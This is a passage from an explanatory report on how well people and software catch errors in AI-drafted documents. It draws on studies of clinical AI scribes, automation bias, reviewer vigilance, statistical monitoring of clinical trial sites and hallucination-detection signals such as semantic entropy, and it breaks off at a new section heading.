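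These experiments measure how far bad advice sways people, which isn't quite the same as reviewer sensitivity. A doctor making a diagnosis may form an opinion about the case before asking the model. A reviewer starts with the model's answer, which probably makes it harder to think of a different one. But reviewers know they are supposed to look for mistakes, while nobody had asked the doctors to do so.

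### Doctors checking AI notes at work

AI scribes draft a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, and the clinician signs it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes this way in July and August 2024. The physicians evaluated 356 of the notes with a survey about four kinds of error. They found omissions in 18% of those 356 and hallucinations in 11.5%, and judged 94.7% free of significant errors, according to Medical Economics (2026).

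So doctors find errors in AI text when they were in the room with the patient and have a form listing what to look for. But these figures include only the errors they found, so they don't show how many were missed. For example, a doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned an allergy won't notice that the note leaves it out.

Reviewers caught a larger share of errors in notes made by speech recognition, an older technology. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and wider healthcare. That removes about 88% of the errors, compared with a third in the simulation with patient messages. The studies differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be that a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, which is easy to spot, whereas a language model's mistake usually leaves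 a sentence that makes sense.

*For the record* also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. If a note contains 30 claims, that is nine seconds per claim, including any typing. A clinician who remembers the consultation may be able to check a claim that fast, but a reviewer who has to find the right row of a statistical table can't.

### Why 6.2% and 24.4% don't give a miss rate

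In August 2026, Bergman and colleagues posted a preprint comparing AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 paired consultations simulated in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *One note in three* that clinicians judging the notes without help found errors in 6.2%.

The team deliberately set the two methods to different sensitivities to put a range around the error rate, so the gap between them doesn't show how many errors the clinicians missed. In 100 notes, the automated reviewer would flag about 24 and the clinicians about six. If all 24 contained a real error, the clinicians caught a quarter of them. If the other 18 were false alarms or trivial errors, the clinicians caught every significant error that the software did. Both may have missed further errors, so the figures are consistent with the clinicians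 having almost any sensitivity. All the authors work for the company whose product they evaluated, which gives them an interest in how errors are counted.

Fox and colleagues show that the share of suspected errors a reviewer upholds can depend heavily on the standard the reviewer applies. They ran three commercial AI scribes on the same consultations and collected suspected errors in the notes. They then gave 1,295 of these to one AI model twice, with different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject each one if it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal reader about to sign the note. The notes and the model were the same both times, so a fourfold gap between two reviewers needn't mean that one of them overlooked anything.

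People also disagree about what counts as an error. In a separate study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of what goes into a clinical note is a matter of judgement, such as whether to include a passing remark about sleep. Reviewers of a study report would have less to disagree about, because a report that gives eight serious adverse events when the table lists eleven is clearly wrong.

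Fox and colleagues also gave two clinicians 46 suspected errors to judge, including 13 that their strict AI panel had rejected. The clinicians accepted all but one as genuine. Doctors therefore seem quick to agree that something is an error once it is pointed out, and the hard part may be finding it. But the study can't rule out that the clinicians were agreeing with whatever the researchers showed them. Fox and colleagues also build evaluation tools commercially, so they too have an interest in the subject. They didn't measure which errors a clinician would catch before signing a document, and they suggest that as the obvious next study.

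### Fluent text seems truer

Text that is easy to process tends to seem true, as Naito points out. In a typical experiment, people read short factual statements in colours that are easy or hard to read against the background, and they judge the easy ones true somewhat more often. This habit usually does little harm, because someone who writes clearly about a subject often knows it. But a language model writes equally smooth sentences whether or not they are accurate, so readers can't use smoothness to judge accuracy.

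It is still mostly an assumption that the findings on trivia printed in colour apply to AI drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes doctors defer to it more, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A proper test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) provides some descriptive evidence. It compares six versions of a review of research on food systems, made with varying amounts of AI help. The model's versions always looked well written and well informed at first glance. The researchers saw the gaps and biases only on closer reading, and could do so because they knew the field. One version grew from 1,500 to 3,342 words when they edited it, so missing material was probably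 a large part of what was wrong with it.

Experts also miss invented citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), specialists judged AI answers to questions about research papers. False citation details were pervasive, but the specialists rarely noticed them, and one did only because the model got that specialist's own name wrong. Such errors now appear in published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates how many by counting citations that match no known work and subtracting the rate from before language models. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted by two computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. But peer reviewers seldom look up references, so these published errors are better evidence that references go unchecked than that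 people miss errors when they check.

Warning reviewers that AI wrote the text may not help much. In experiments that Naito cites, people rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true. A reviewer who trusts every claim a little less will raise more false alarms, but won't necessarily get better at telling wrong claims from correct ones.

### People defer to the machine

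Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest medical estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

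| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists misread more than half of these mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The first column includes any help from correct suggestions, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy may have been lower than 80%, and wrong suggestions may have done somewhat less harm than the table implies. The effect is still very large, given that only ten correct suggestions led up to it.

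A company could create the same kind of trust by accident. Checking every claim in a new drafting tool's first ten reports is a sensible way to learn its error rate, but if those reports contain no errors, reviewers will read the eleventh with the same trust the radiologists had at their eleventh mammogram.

Of the four mechanisms, deference has the best evidence from studies of generative AI, because the GPT-4o trial randomly assigned people to receive faulty or sound suggestions. Deference probably also played a part in the patient-message simulation, but the results don't distinguish doctors who trusted the draft from those who read it carelessly.

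### Rare errors are easier to miss

In laboratory versions of airport baggage screening, people miss a much larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. They get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner. Naito applies the same idea to AI output, reasoning that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them.

Hallucinations are now rare in some kinds of AI text. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only two contained hallucinations, though 25 had omissions. A reviewer who encounters a hallucination in only one of every 50 summaries may stop expecting them.

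Better drafts can therefore have as many errors left after review as worse ones. To take invented numbers, if a draft has ten errors and the reviewer catches 80%, two remain. If a newer model's draft has only four, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 40%, an average of 2.4 remain. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator had the same worry about AI scribes.

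*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests part of this on an AI reviewer, which is cheap to experiment on. The reviewer could look up lines of a draft in the source at a cost of three minutes each, and an error that escaped cost ten hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it paid off only if the chance of an error exceeded

27 minutes / 600 minutes = 4.5%

The experimenters then gave the reviewer drafts of which 30% were wrong, but told it that the rate was 3%. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it had the true rate. Given the rate it was told, skipping those lookups was the right decision. People may behave the same way, in which case telling them the measured error rate will do more than telling them to be more careful. But this experiment covers only the decision to look. The baggage experiments suggest that people who do look still notice less, though that evidence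 comes from a task quite unlike reading a report.

### Attention falls over long tasks

The classic test of sustained attention dates from the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was studying the problems of radar operators. People watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Naito treats such limits on vigilance as one reason an institution can review only so much.

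Reviewing a document is less monotonous than watching a dial, and reviewers can take breaks, reread pages or start with the hardest section, so their attention may decline more slowly. But checking 400 claims at six minutes each takes a full working week, and a reviewer's attention is probably worse on Friday afternoon than on Monday morning. A company could measure the decline by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in a session. It would need to vary the order of the sections between reviewers, because otherwise the late errors might simply be harder to find.

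### What helps reviewers catch more

The most obvious measure is to open the source beside each claim. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so making verification easier should reduce deference as well as save time. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked 25 defective drafts at each of several limits on lookups. It caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. A person with nine lookups wouldn't be perfect. But the result with no lookups suggests that reviewers who read a draft without the tables open may miss errors, because a plausible wrong number looks the same as a right one.

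A reviewer checking a number in an AI draft needs to see the table row it came from. The model's explanation is a poor substitute, because the same model wrote the number. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adding a rationale doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

Asking reviewers for an answer before showing them the draft is a more direct way to reduce deference. In experiments with other decision aids, people who had to answer first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it relied less on wrong advice, though they liked the system less. In a study report, reviewers can do this for doses and counts if the draft's numbers are blanked out. The method works less well for an interpretation, because the reviewer's sentence will differ from the model's even if both are sound, and someone has to decide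 whether the difference matters.

A list of error types also seems to help. In the second phase of *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, the specialists had a list of known errors, and particular kinds of hallucination became some of the problems they identified most often. The specialists weren't randomly assigned to work with or without the list, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, a list takes little effort to make. For a study report, it might include a number from the wrong row, events attributed to the wrong treatment group, and a citation to a work that doesn't exist.

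A second reader helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If one reader catches 60% of errors and a second does equally well independently, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

But suppose three of the five consequential errors are easy to spot and two are hard, so that any reader has a 90% chance of catching each easy one and a 15% chance of catching each hard one. Each reader still catches 60% of the errors on average, but two readers together catch only about 70%, because both tend to miss the hard ones. The second reader may also read less carefully, knowing that a colleague has already checked the text.

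It would make more sense to give the second reader a different job. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot because the reader has to recognise something that isn't there. Software has the same weakness. In a test reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), no AI system caught seven of the planted errors, and all seven were omissions. While the first reader traces the draft's claims to the tables, the second could go through the tables and look for each death and serious adverse event in the draft.

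The research on attention supports splitting the work into shorter batches, which loses little working time if reviewers have other work to do in between. The right batch length for document review is a guess, but half an hour is a reasonable first try because Mackworth's watchers began to miss more signals after about that long. Planted errors would show whether reviewers catch more in shorter batches.

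### Whether reviewers check better when they have less to check

Targeted checking is appealing partly because a reviewer given 40 claims should check each one better than a reviewer given 400. The evidence for this is indirect, and the benefit depends on how the saved time is used.

Naito cites research that found that when a promotion cuts the time patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The simplest explanation is that less time per item makes checks worse, so more time should make them better, though a promotion may also change an examiner's habits in other ways.

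ADAMON gives some reason to doubt that monitors find more problems per record when they have fewer records to check. Its monitors reported problems in about the same share of fully checked records whether their workload was heavy or light. This may be because the lighter plan also cut their hours.

Length can't be the whole problem either. The radiologists judged one image at a time, and the doctors in the simulation read messages to patients rather than 300-page reports, yet both groups were badly misled. Giving people less to read doesn't stop them from deferring to the AI or trusting a draft because it is fluent.

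Targeted checking should help with rare errors, though, if the targeting is good. In the running example, 1.25% of all 400 claims contain consequential errors, compared with 10% of the 40 critical claims. A reviewer who checks only those 40 will come across such errors eight times as often, and so has more reason to keep looking.

Suppose that reviewers catch a third of the errors they read, as in the simulation with patient messages, and that this share stays the same when they have fewer claims to check. Reading all 400 claims then takes 40 hours and catches an average of 1.7 of the five consequential errors. Reading only the 40 critical claims takes four hours and catches 1.3. To match the full review, someone reading only the critical claims would have to catch about 42% of the errors in them instead of 33%.

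Some of the saved time could be used to have a second person check the 40 claims independently. Together, the two readers would find up to 56% of the errors in those claims, or 2.2 of the five overall, in eight hours. One person reading everything would find fewer in 40 hours. The 2.2 assumes that the two readers don't tend to miss the same errors, and they probably do. If they found only 45%, that would be 1.8 errors, still slightly more than the full review finds, in a fifth of the time. But a company that only cuts its reviewers' hours and hopes they will concentrate harder should expect them to find about 1.3 errors.

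## How trial statisticians pick out suspect sites

Checking 40 claims instead of 400 works only if somebody picks the right 40. Trial sponsors face a similar problem when a trial has 200 hospitals and monitors can visit only 20 this year, because they want to send monitors where the problems are worst. A sponsor can compare all the sites' data statistically to find unusual ones, or it can set limits in advance, for example on overdue forms, and send a monitor to any site that exceeds them. Researchers have tested both methods, and neither has proved reliable enough for a sponsor to ignore the sites that method doesn't flag.

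### Comparing each site with the rest

Venet, Doffagne and colleagues (2012) set out the principles of central statistical monitoring in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials*. Several of them worked for the International Drug Development Institute (IDDI), which sells statistical services for clinical trials and later applied for a patent, *Method for central statistical monitoring of data* (Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues, 2015).

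The method relies on every site following the same protocol and filling in the same forms, so blood pressures at one hospital should look much like those at another, apart from chance and ordinary differences between patients. Statisticians test almost every variable, including those that don't matter to the trial's result, because staff may be careless with measurements they think nobody needs. The tests cover averages, missing values, numbers of adverse events and how much a patient's readings change between visits. Some check for signs of invented data, such as too many readings ending in the same digit or clinic visits on Sundays.

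Suppose a trial has ten sites with 20 patients each, and staff measure each patient's systolic blood pressure at six visits. A statistician calculates the standard deviation of each patient's six readings, which measures how much they vary, and then averages the standard deviations at each site.

| Site | Average blood pressure (mmHg) | Average variation within a patient (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 134 | 8.1 |
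| B | 131 | 9.4 |
| C | 137 | 7.6 |
| D | 129 | 8.8 |
| E | 133 | 10.2 |
| F | 135 | 7.2 |
| G | 130 | 9.0 |
| H | 136 | 8.5 |
| I | 132 | 9.7 |
| J | 133 | 2.1 |

Site J's average blood pressure is perfectly ordinary, but its patients' readings hardly change. At the other nine sites the variation averages 8.7, and those nine figures have a standard deviation of 0.98. The test statistic for site J is

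t = (2.1 − 8.7) / (0.98 × √(1 + 1/9)) = −6.4

where the square root allows for the uncertainty in an average of only nine sites. If site J were like the others, a result this extreme would occur about once in 5,000 times, so the p-value is 0.0002.

Statisticians then combine the tests into one score. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) describes how software from CluePoints, a company that sells central monitoring, calculates it. The software averages the tests' p-values on a logarithmic scale, giving less weight to tests that largely repeat each other. It then calculates the probability p that chance alone would produce an average that low. The score is −log₁₀(p), so a score above 1.3 means that p is below 5%.

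If four other tests on site J gave unremarkable p-values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average of all five on this scale would be 0.094. If the tests were independent, an ordinary site would get an average that low less than 1% of the time, and site J's score would be about 2.1.

Real software typically runs at least 500 tests per site. One strange result among 500 barely changes the average, so the software also raises alerts about individual tests. But at a threshold of 5%, 500 independent tests would produce about 25 alerts at a site with nothing wrong, so the study team has to decide which ones deserve attention.

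Finally, someone investigates the site. At site J, a monitor might find that a nurse copies the previous visit's reading, or that the patients' blood pressure really is unusually steady. Venet and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an eye-disease trial. One patient's record showed a blood pressure of 130/80 and 16 breaths a minute at six consecutive visits, then 120/80 and 16 breaths a minute at the next three. Each value was plausible, so a monitor comparing the form with the chart could easily have passed them all.

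### Allowing for ordinary differences between sites

Patients in Japan are shorter on average than patients in the Netherlands, and a test that ignored this would flag honest sites in both countries. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, deal with this by treating each patient's value as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the site and the patient's own deviation. Some of these researchers also worked for IDDI. Under their model, the variance of a site's average is

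σ_c² + σ_r² / N

where σ_c is the standard deviation between sites, σ_r is the standard deviation between patients at the same site, and N is the site's number of patients.

In one real trial, the estimated standard deviations for height were 3.55 cm between sites and 9.48 cm between patients. Suppose the 50 patients at one site are 4 cm shorter than average. A test that ignored variation between sites would put this site three standard errors from the average and flag it. The mixed model, which accounts for that variation, puts it only about one standard deviation away, which is unremarkable.

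Whether a site is flagged also depends on how many patients it has. A site whose patients are 8 cm shorter than average is 2.1 standard deviations away if it has 50 patients, just enough to be flagged at the usual 5% level. With five patients, it is 1.4 away and is not flagged. The method is therefore weakest early in a trial, when sites have few patients and correcting a problem would do the most good.

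The same model exposed a batch of badly calibrated thermometers in a trial with 218 sites. The readings were slightly too low but still within the permitted range, so they passed the automatic checks. The model flagged 10 of the 12 sites in the country with the faulty thermometers and only two of the other 206.

It could do this because few sites had the fault. Desmet and colleagues calculated that the basic procedure breaks down once more than about a fifth of sites share a problem, because the faulty sites distort the average and spread used for comparison. If every site has the same fault, none looks unusual. Wang, Schuette and Kam give the same warning in *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*. The FDA uses CluePoints' software to help choose sites for inspection, and Wang and colleagues say it works best with at least ten sites.

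### What the tests catch and what they miss

These tests can reveal fabrication because inventing data with realistic statistical properties is very difficult, as Baigent, Harrell and colleagues (2008) point out in *Ensuring trial validity by data quality assurance and diversification of monitoring methods*. In a European stroke trial, monitors suspected one site with 438 patients, but neither intensive monitoring nor an external audit could settle whether the staff had done anything wrong. According to Venet and colleagues, the organisers eventually excluded the site because the levels of the trial drugs in its patients' blood differed from those at all the other sites and didn't fit the doses in the protocol.

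The tests can also find innocent misunderstandings. At one site in a skin-disease trial, the software flagged that patients seemed to be receiving unusually little of the drug. The monitor checked the scales and how staff weighed the drug, but the cause was a misunderstanding about what to report.

Statistical tests will almost always miss a single copying error that gives a plausible value. If someone at site J types 124 instead of 142 for one of its 120 blood pressure readings, the mistake lowers the site's average by 0.15 mmHg, which is too little for any comparison between sites to detect. The tests also can't detect problems outside the database, such as a missing signature on a consent form.

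To find faults that affect a whole trial, statisticians need comparisons other than those between sites. In one psychiatric trial, patients could join only if they scored below 20 on a symptom scale. The designers had expected about half to qualify, but two thirds did. Venet and colleagues compared scores at first assessment with those just before randomisation and concluded that investigators tended to report lower scores the second time, which made more patients eligible. If investigators at every site did this, comparing sites would not have revealed it.

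An unusual site may also have nothing wrong with it. In a trial of a digestive disease, the software raised 19 alerts about one site. The study team dismissed 15 immediately, because the site had unusually ill patients and its country's version of the protocol left out some assessments. The other four were worth investigating and led staff to supply missing data and report more adverse events. The site's overall score still rose from 1.6 to 3.3, because its patients were different.

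### Triggered monitoring and TEMPER

In triggered monitoring, the trial team sets thresholds in advance and visits the sites that cross the most of them. A site might cross one by returning fewer than 80% of its forms and having more than 20 outstanding, or another by giving the treatment to a patient whose test results were outside the safe range. The method needs no statistical test and can work from the first patient, but it finds only the kinds of problem the team thought to define.

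The British study TEMPER tested whether triggers lead monitors to the right sites. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, used three cancer trials that already had triggers. Whenever a trial team chose a site because of its triggers, the researchers matched it with a site that had a low trigger score but a similar number of patients and a similar length of time in the trial. Monitors visited both sites, usually within four weeks of each other, and planned the same checks for each.

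There were 42 pairs. The main measure was the share of sites with at least one major or critical finding that neither central monitoring nor an earlier visit had revealed.

| Findings counted | Triggered sites | Untriggered sites | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| All except re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
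| All except any consent issue | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |

Stenning and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of at least 30 points, and the main result rules out a difference that large. They called the triggers "not sufficiently discriminatory". A team that visited only the triggered sites would have missed a serious finding at four out of five of the others.

Re-consent means asking participants to sign again when the information about a trial changes, in this case usually because of a small update to the list of side effects. Both triggered and untriggered sites were often late with it. At nine untriggered sites and one triggered site, the only serious findings were about re-consent, so leaving these findings out widened the gap between the two groups. An independent committee had recommended this second analysis before anyone ran the first, so the choice wasn't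 a response to the first result. The second analysis suggests that the triggers helped somewhat to identify sites with serious problems. But even with re-consent left out, nearly 60% of the untriggered sites had a serious finding.

This is probably partly because the triggers did not match the findings. More than 70% of the major and critical findings concerned consent, but only one of the specific triggers, in one of the three trials, involved consent forms, and it measured whether sites had returned them. The best predictors were slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations and the trial team's "general concern" about a site, and even these were modest. Late forms and high recruitment, both common triggers elsewhere, had no clear predictive value.

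The comparison was imperfect because monitors knew which sites had triggered a visit and checked more consent forms there, although the committee that reviewed the grading of every serious finding didn't know which sites these were. The main measure also left out problems the trial office already knew about, which may be the ones triggers are best at exposing. None of the findings, even those graded serious, cast doubt on the results of the three trials.

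Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, calculate from TEMPER's main result that the triggers picked out 52% of the sites with serious findings. That figure is misleading because, by design, half of the sites compared were triggered ones. These trials normally visited fewer than 10% of their sites a year. If a trial with 100 sites visited the ten its triggers selected, then at TEMPER's rates about nine of those ten would have a serious finding, as would about 73 of the other 90. The triggers would have picked out 11% of the sites with serious findings, compared with 10% if the ten were chosen at random. Leaving out re-consent raises the 11% only to 14%. These estimates assume that TEMPER's untriggered sites were typical of other untriggered sites.

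In a follow-up study, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) examined whether better central checks could have made the visits unnecessary. They reviewed all 312 major and critical findings from TEMPER's 94 visits, ten of which were outside the matched pairs. They concluded that central processes could in theory have prevented or detected 306 of the findings (98%). A simple log of when each patient had signed a consent form again would have addressed 163.

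They rightly call this a best case, because they already knew what the monitors had found and judged whether each process was practical partly from a survey that 87 of 450 people answered. The figure of more than 90% in the review that the FDA cited in 2013 had the same weakness. According to Venet and colleagues, who attribute the review to investigators at the UK Medical Research Council, the trial's central database had actually revealed only 28% of the monitors' findings, and another 67% would have required checks that nobody was doing.

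### How accurate the statistical flags are

The most encouraging result for statistical monitoring comes from a short conference report on a large international trial, *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015). Over a year, a senior monitor visited 12 sites with high statistical scores and nine with low scores in the same countries. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites, one of them serious, but at only two of the nine low-scoring sites. If the scores were unrelated to the problems, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 460 times.

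The comparison was a harder test of the scores than it looks, because local staff had named the nine low-scoring sites as potentially problematic. The scores therefore did better than the suspicions of staff who knew the sites. But ten of the 11 high-scoring sites with problems had only minor findings that suggested sloppy practice. The report also doesn't say whether the monitor knew the scores, and knowing them could have affected how hard the monitor looked for problems.

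*Central site monitoring* (Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues, 2014) describes a tougher test, in which the FDA gave outside analysts data from four new drug applications. Two of the applications contained data that FDA inspectors had judged unreliable. The analysts didn't know which two, or which sites the FDA had inspected. They identified both applications correctly, which a random guess would do one time in six.

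The results for individual sites are more informative. The FDA had inspected 21 of the 413 sites. The analysts gave their highest rating, "High Concern", to five of the six where inspectors had found serious problems and to only one of the other 15. One clue came from a site that should have put two patients on treatment A for each one on treatment B but had put nine in a row on B. If each assignment were independent, the chance that any particular nine patients would all get B would be about one in 20,000. Inspectors had found that this site had not followed the rules for keeping treatments secret.

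The sponsors had already monitored all these trials and finalised the databases, so the analysts were finding problems that site visits had left behind. But there are reasons for caution:

- The five correct ratings all came from one application. In the other, the analysts had no concerns about the site with serious problems, because its faults were in drug records they didn't have. Their only "High Concern" rating among the inspected sites in that application went to one with minor problems.
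- Counting milder ratings as flags would have made the method useless. The analysts had at least some concern about 13 of the 15 sites with problems, but also about at least five of the six without.
- The paper puts the number of "High Concern" sites at 25 in one place and 17 in another. Inspectors had visited only six of them, so nobody knows how many of the rest were false alarms.
- Most sites had fewer than ten participants, too few for the planned statistical tests to work well alone. The analysts relied mainly on looking at graphs, so the result depends on their judgement and doesn't validate an automatic score.

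Other researchers have planted invented data to see whether statistical methods would find it. Lindblad and colleagues describe an experiment in which three doctors made up data for three of 18 sites. The method flagged one of the three and also one honest site. Cragg and colleagues' 2021 review covers another experiment, in which the most sensitive version of the method caught six of the seven sites with planted data. But even the version with the fewest false alarms per correct flag picked out 11 sites, of which eight were honest.

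That review covers 30 reports on using central data to choose sites, only eight of which gave enough information to calculate any measure of accuracy. TEMPER was the only controlled study planned in advance. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method of statistical or triggered monitoring had yet been shown to classify sites reliably enough to justify wider use, though they suggested that trials could combine the two.

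Current guidance on writing trial protocols is more positive. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* states that central statistical monitoring "has been shown to improve multiple indicators of data quality". That may be true, but the indicators can improve without the data improving.

### Whether flagged sites improved

The largest study of such indicators, by de Viron and colleagues, covers 159 trials that used CluePoints' software. They selected 1,111 sites with scores above 1.3 where the trial team had investigated an alert. Some sites entered the analysis more than once. In 83% of cases, the score was lower by the time the team closed its investigation.

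Some sites' scores would have improved even without central monitoring, because of regression to the mean. An extreme score is usually partly bad luck, so a site's next score is likely to be closer to average. To estimate the size of this effect, de Viron and colleagues retrospectively calculated scores for two older trials that had not used central monitoring. In those trials, 56% of high-scoring sites had improved by the end.

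The gap between 83% and 56% is large, but the comparison is weak. It includes only 43 sites from the two older trials, of which three of eight improved in one trial and 21 of 35 in the other. The final score was also measured at different points. Teams using the software decided when to close an investigation, and they may have tended to do so once the figures looked better. In the older trials, the final score came from the end of the trial.

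A lower score also means only that a site's data look more like other sites' data. A nurse who had been copying old blood pressure readings could lower the score by taking real readings or by inventing more varied ones. All five researchers work for CluePoints, own its stock, or both. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show how many of a trial's real problems the software finds.

The same group had earlier studied key risk indicators, measures a sponsor chooses in advance, such as the rate of adverse events (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?*, 2022). In that study too, 83% of the at-risk sites improved. The benefit may therefore come largely from someone following up an alert, whatever method produced it.

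A sponsor can learn more about its method by also visiting some unflagged sites chosen at random, though this takes many visits. Even if monitors find no serious problem at ten such sites, up to about a quarter of all the unflagged sites could still have one.

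## Whether software can pick out wrong passages in AI text

Central statistical monitoring finds an unusual hospital by comparing it with the others in the trial. A single drafted report has no such comparison group, so software has to use other signs of error. It can measure the model's statistical uncertainty when generating each claim, or a separate reviewer, usually another language model, can compare each claim with its source.

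Both methods should be judged by their targeting accuracy, the share of the errors that end up in the part people read. Overall accuracy scores don't measure this. In the running example, 395 of the 400 claims contain no consequential error, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about almost 99% of them but catch no errors.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing among the likely ones. A probability of 0.95 for "eleven" suggests that no other number was likely, while 0.4 suggests that others were. Generating the text already produces these probabilities, but a low one may only mean that the model had several ways to write the same thing, such as "eleven" and "11".

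Software can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Here too, a program that compares wording would count "eleven participants" and "11 patients" as a disagreement.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this problem by measuring how far the answers differ in meaning. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, the software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

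H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the model answers ten times how many participants in the treatment group had a serious adverse event. Six answers mean eleven, three mean eight and one means twelve. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A company might have a person check every claim with an entropy above 0.5.

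If the right number is eleven but the model takes its figure from the placebo column every time, it could answer "eight" in all ten attempts, with a word probability of 0.97. All three signals would then rank this among the safest claims in the report, because the probability is high, the answers agree and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

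### Errors the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested these signals separately on errors that varied and errors that the model repeated. They used trivia and science questions, and counted an error as repeated if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original. Each score below is the probability that a signal ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

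| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to do poorly by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the answers agreed. The result for word probability is more informative. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that still holds for today's much stronger models, a growing share of the errors left in AI drafts will be the kind these signals miss.

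*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how this affects targeting accuracy. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions on company filings. Most questions required finding numbers in a table and calculating something from them, which is close to what a drafting tool does with a trial's statistical tables. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. One model, Qwen3-8B, got 30% of the questions wrong, and nearly two thirds of its wrong answers were confident. About one in eight of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers were confident.

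Wang then ranked the answers by suspicion and calculated how many errors people would see if they reviewed the top 20%.

| Ranking method | Share of all errors | Share of confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 20% |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 32–37% | 7–23% |
| That judgement combined with word probabilities | 38% | 11–25% |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 38–45% | 26–40% |

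Reviewers who checked Llama's answers in order of the model's own confidence, lowest first, caught only 7% of the high-confidence errors, well below what they would catch in random order, because they spent their time on low-confidence answers.

These figures slightly understate how well the methods work. The models got between 30% and 40% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could fit only half to two thirds of the errors into the top 20%. A good draft has far fewer errors, so the top 20% could hold all of them, but the study doesn't show how well the methods would work on such a draft. If they worked equally well, reading the 80 highest-ranked of the 400 claims in the running example would cover about two of the five consequential errors.

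The probe, a small statistical model that estimates from the network's internal activity whether an answer is correct, did best. But it requires access to that activity, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also did much worse on another, so each new task would need its own probe.

### A second model that reads the source

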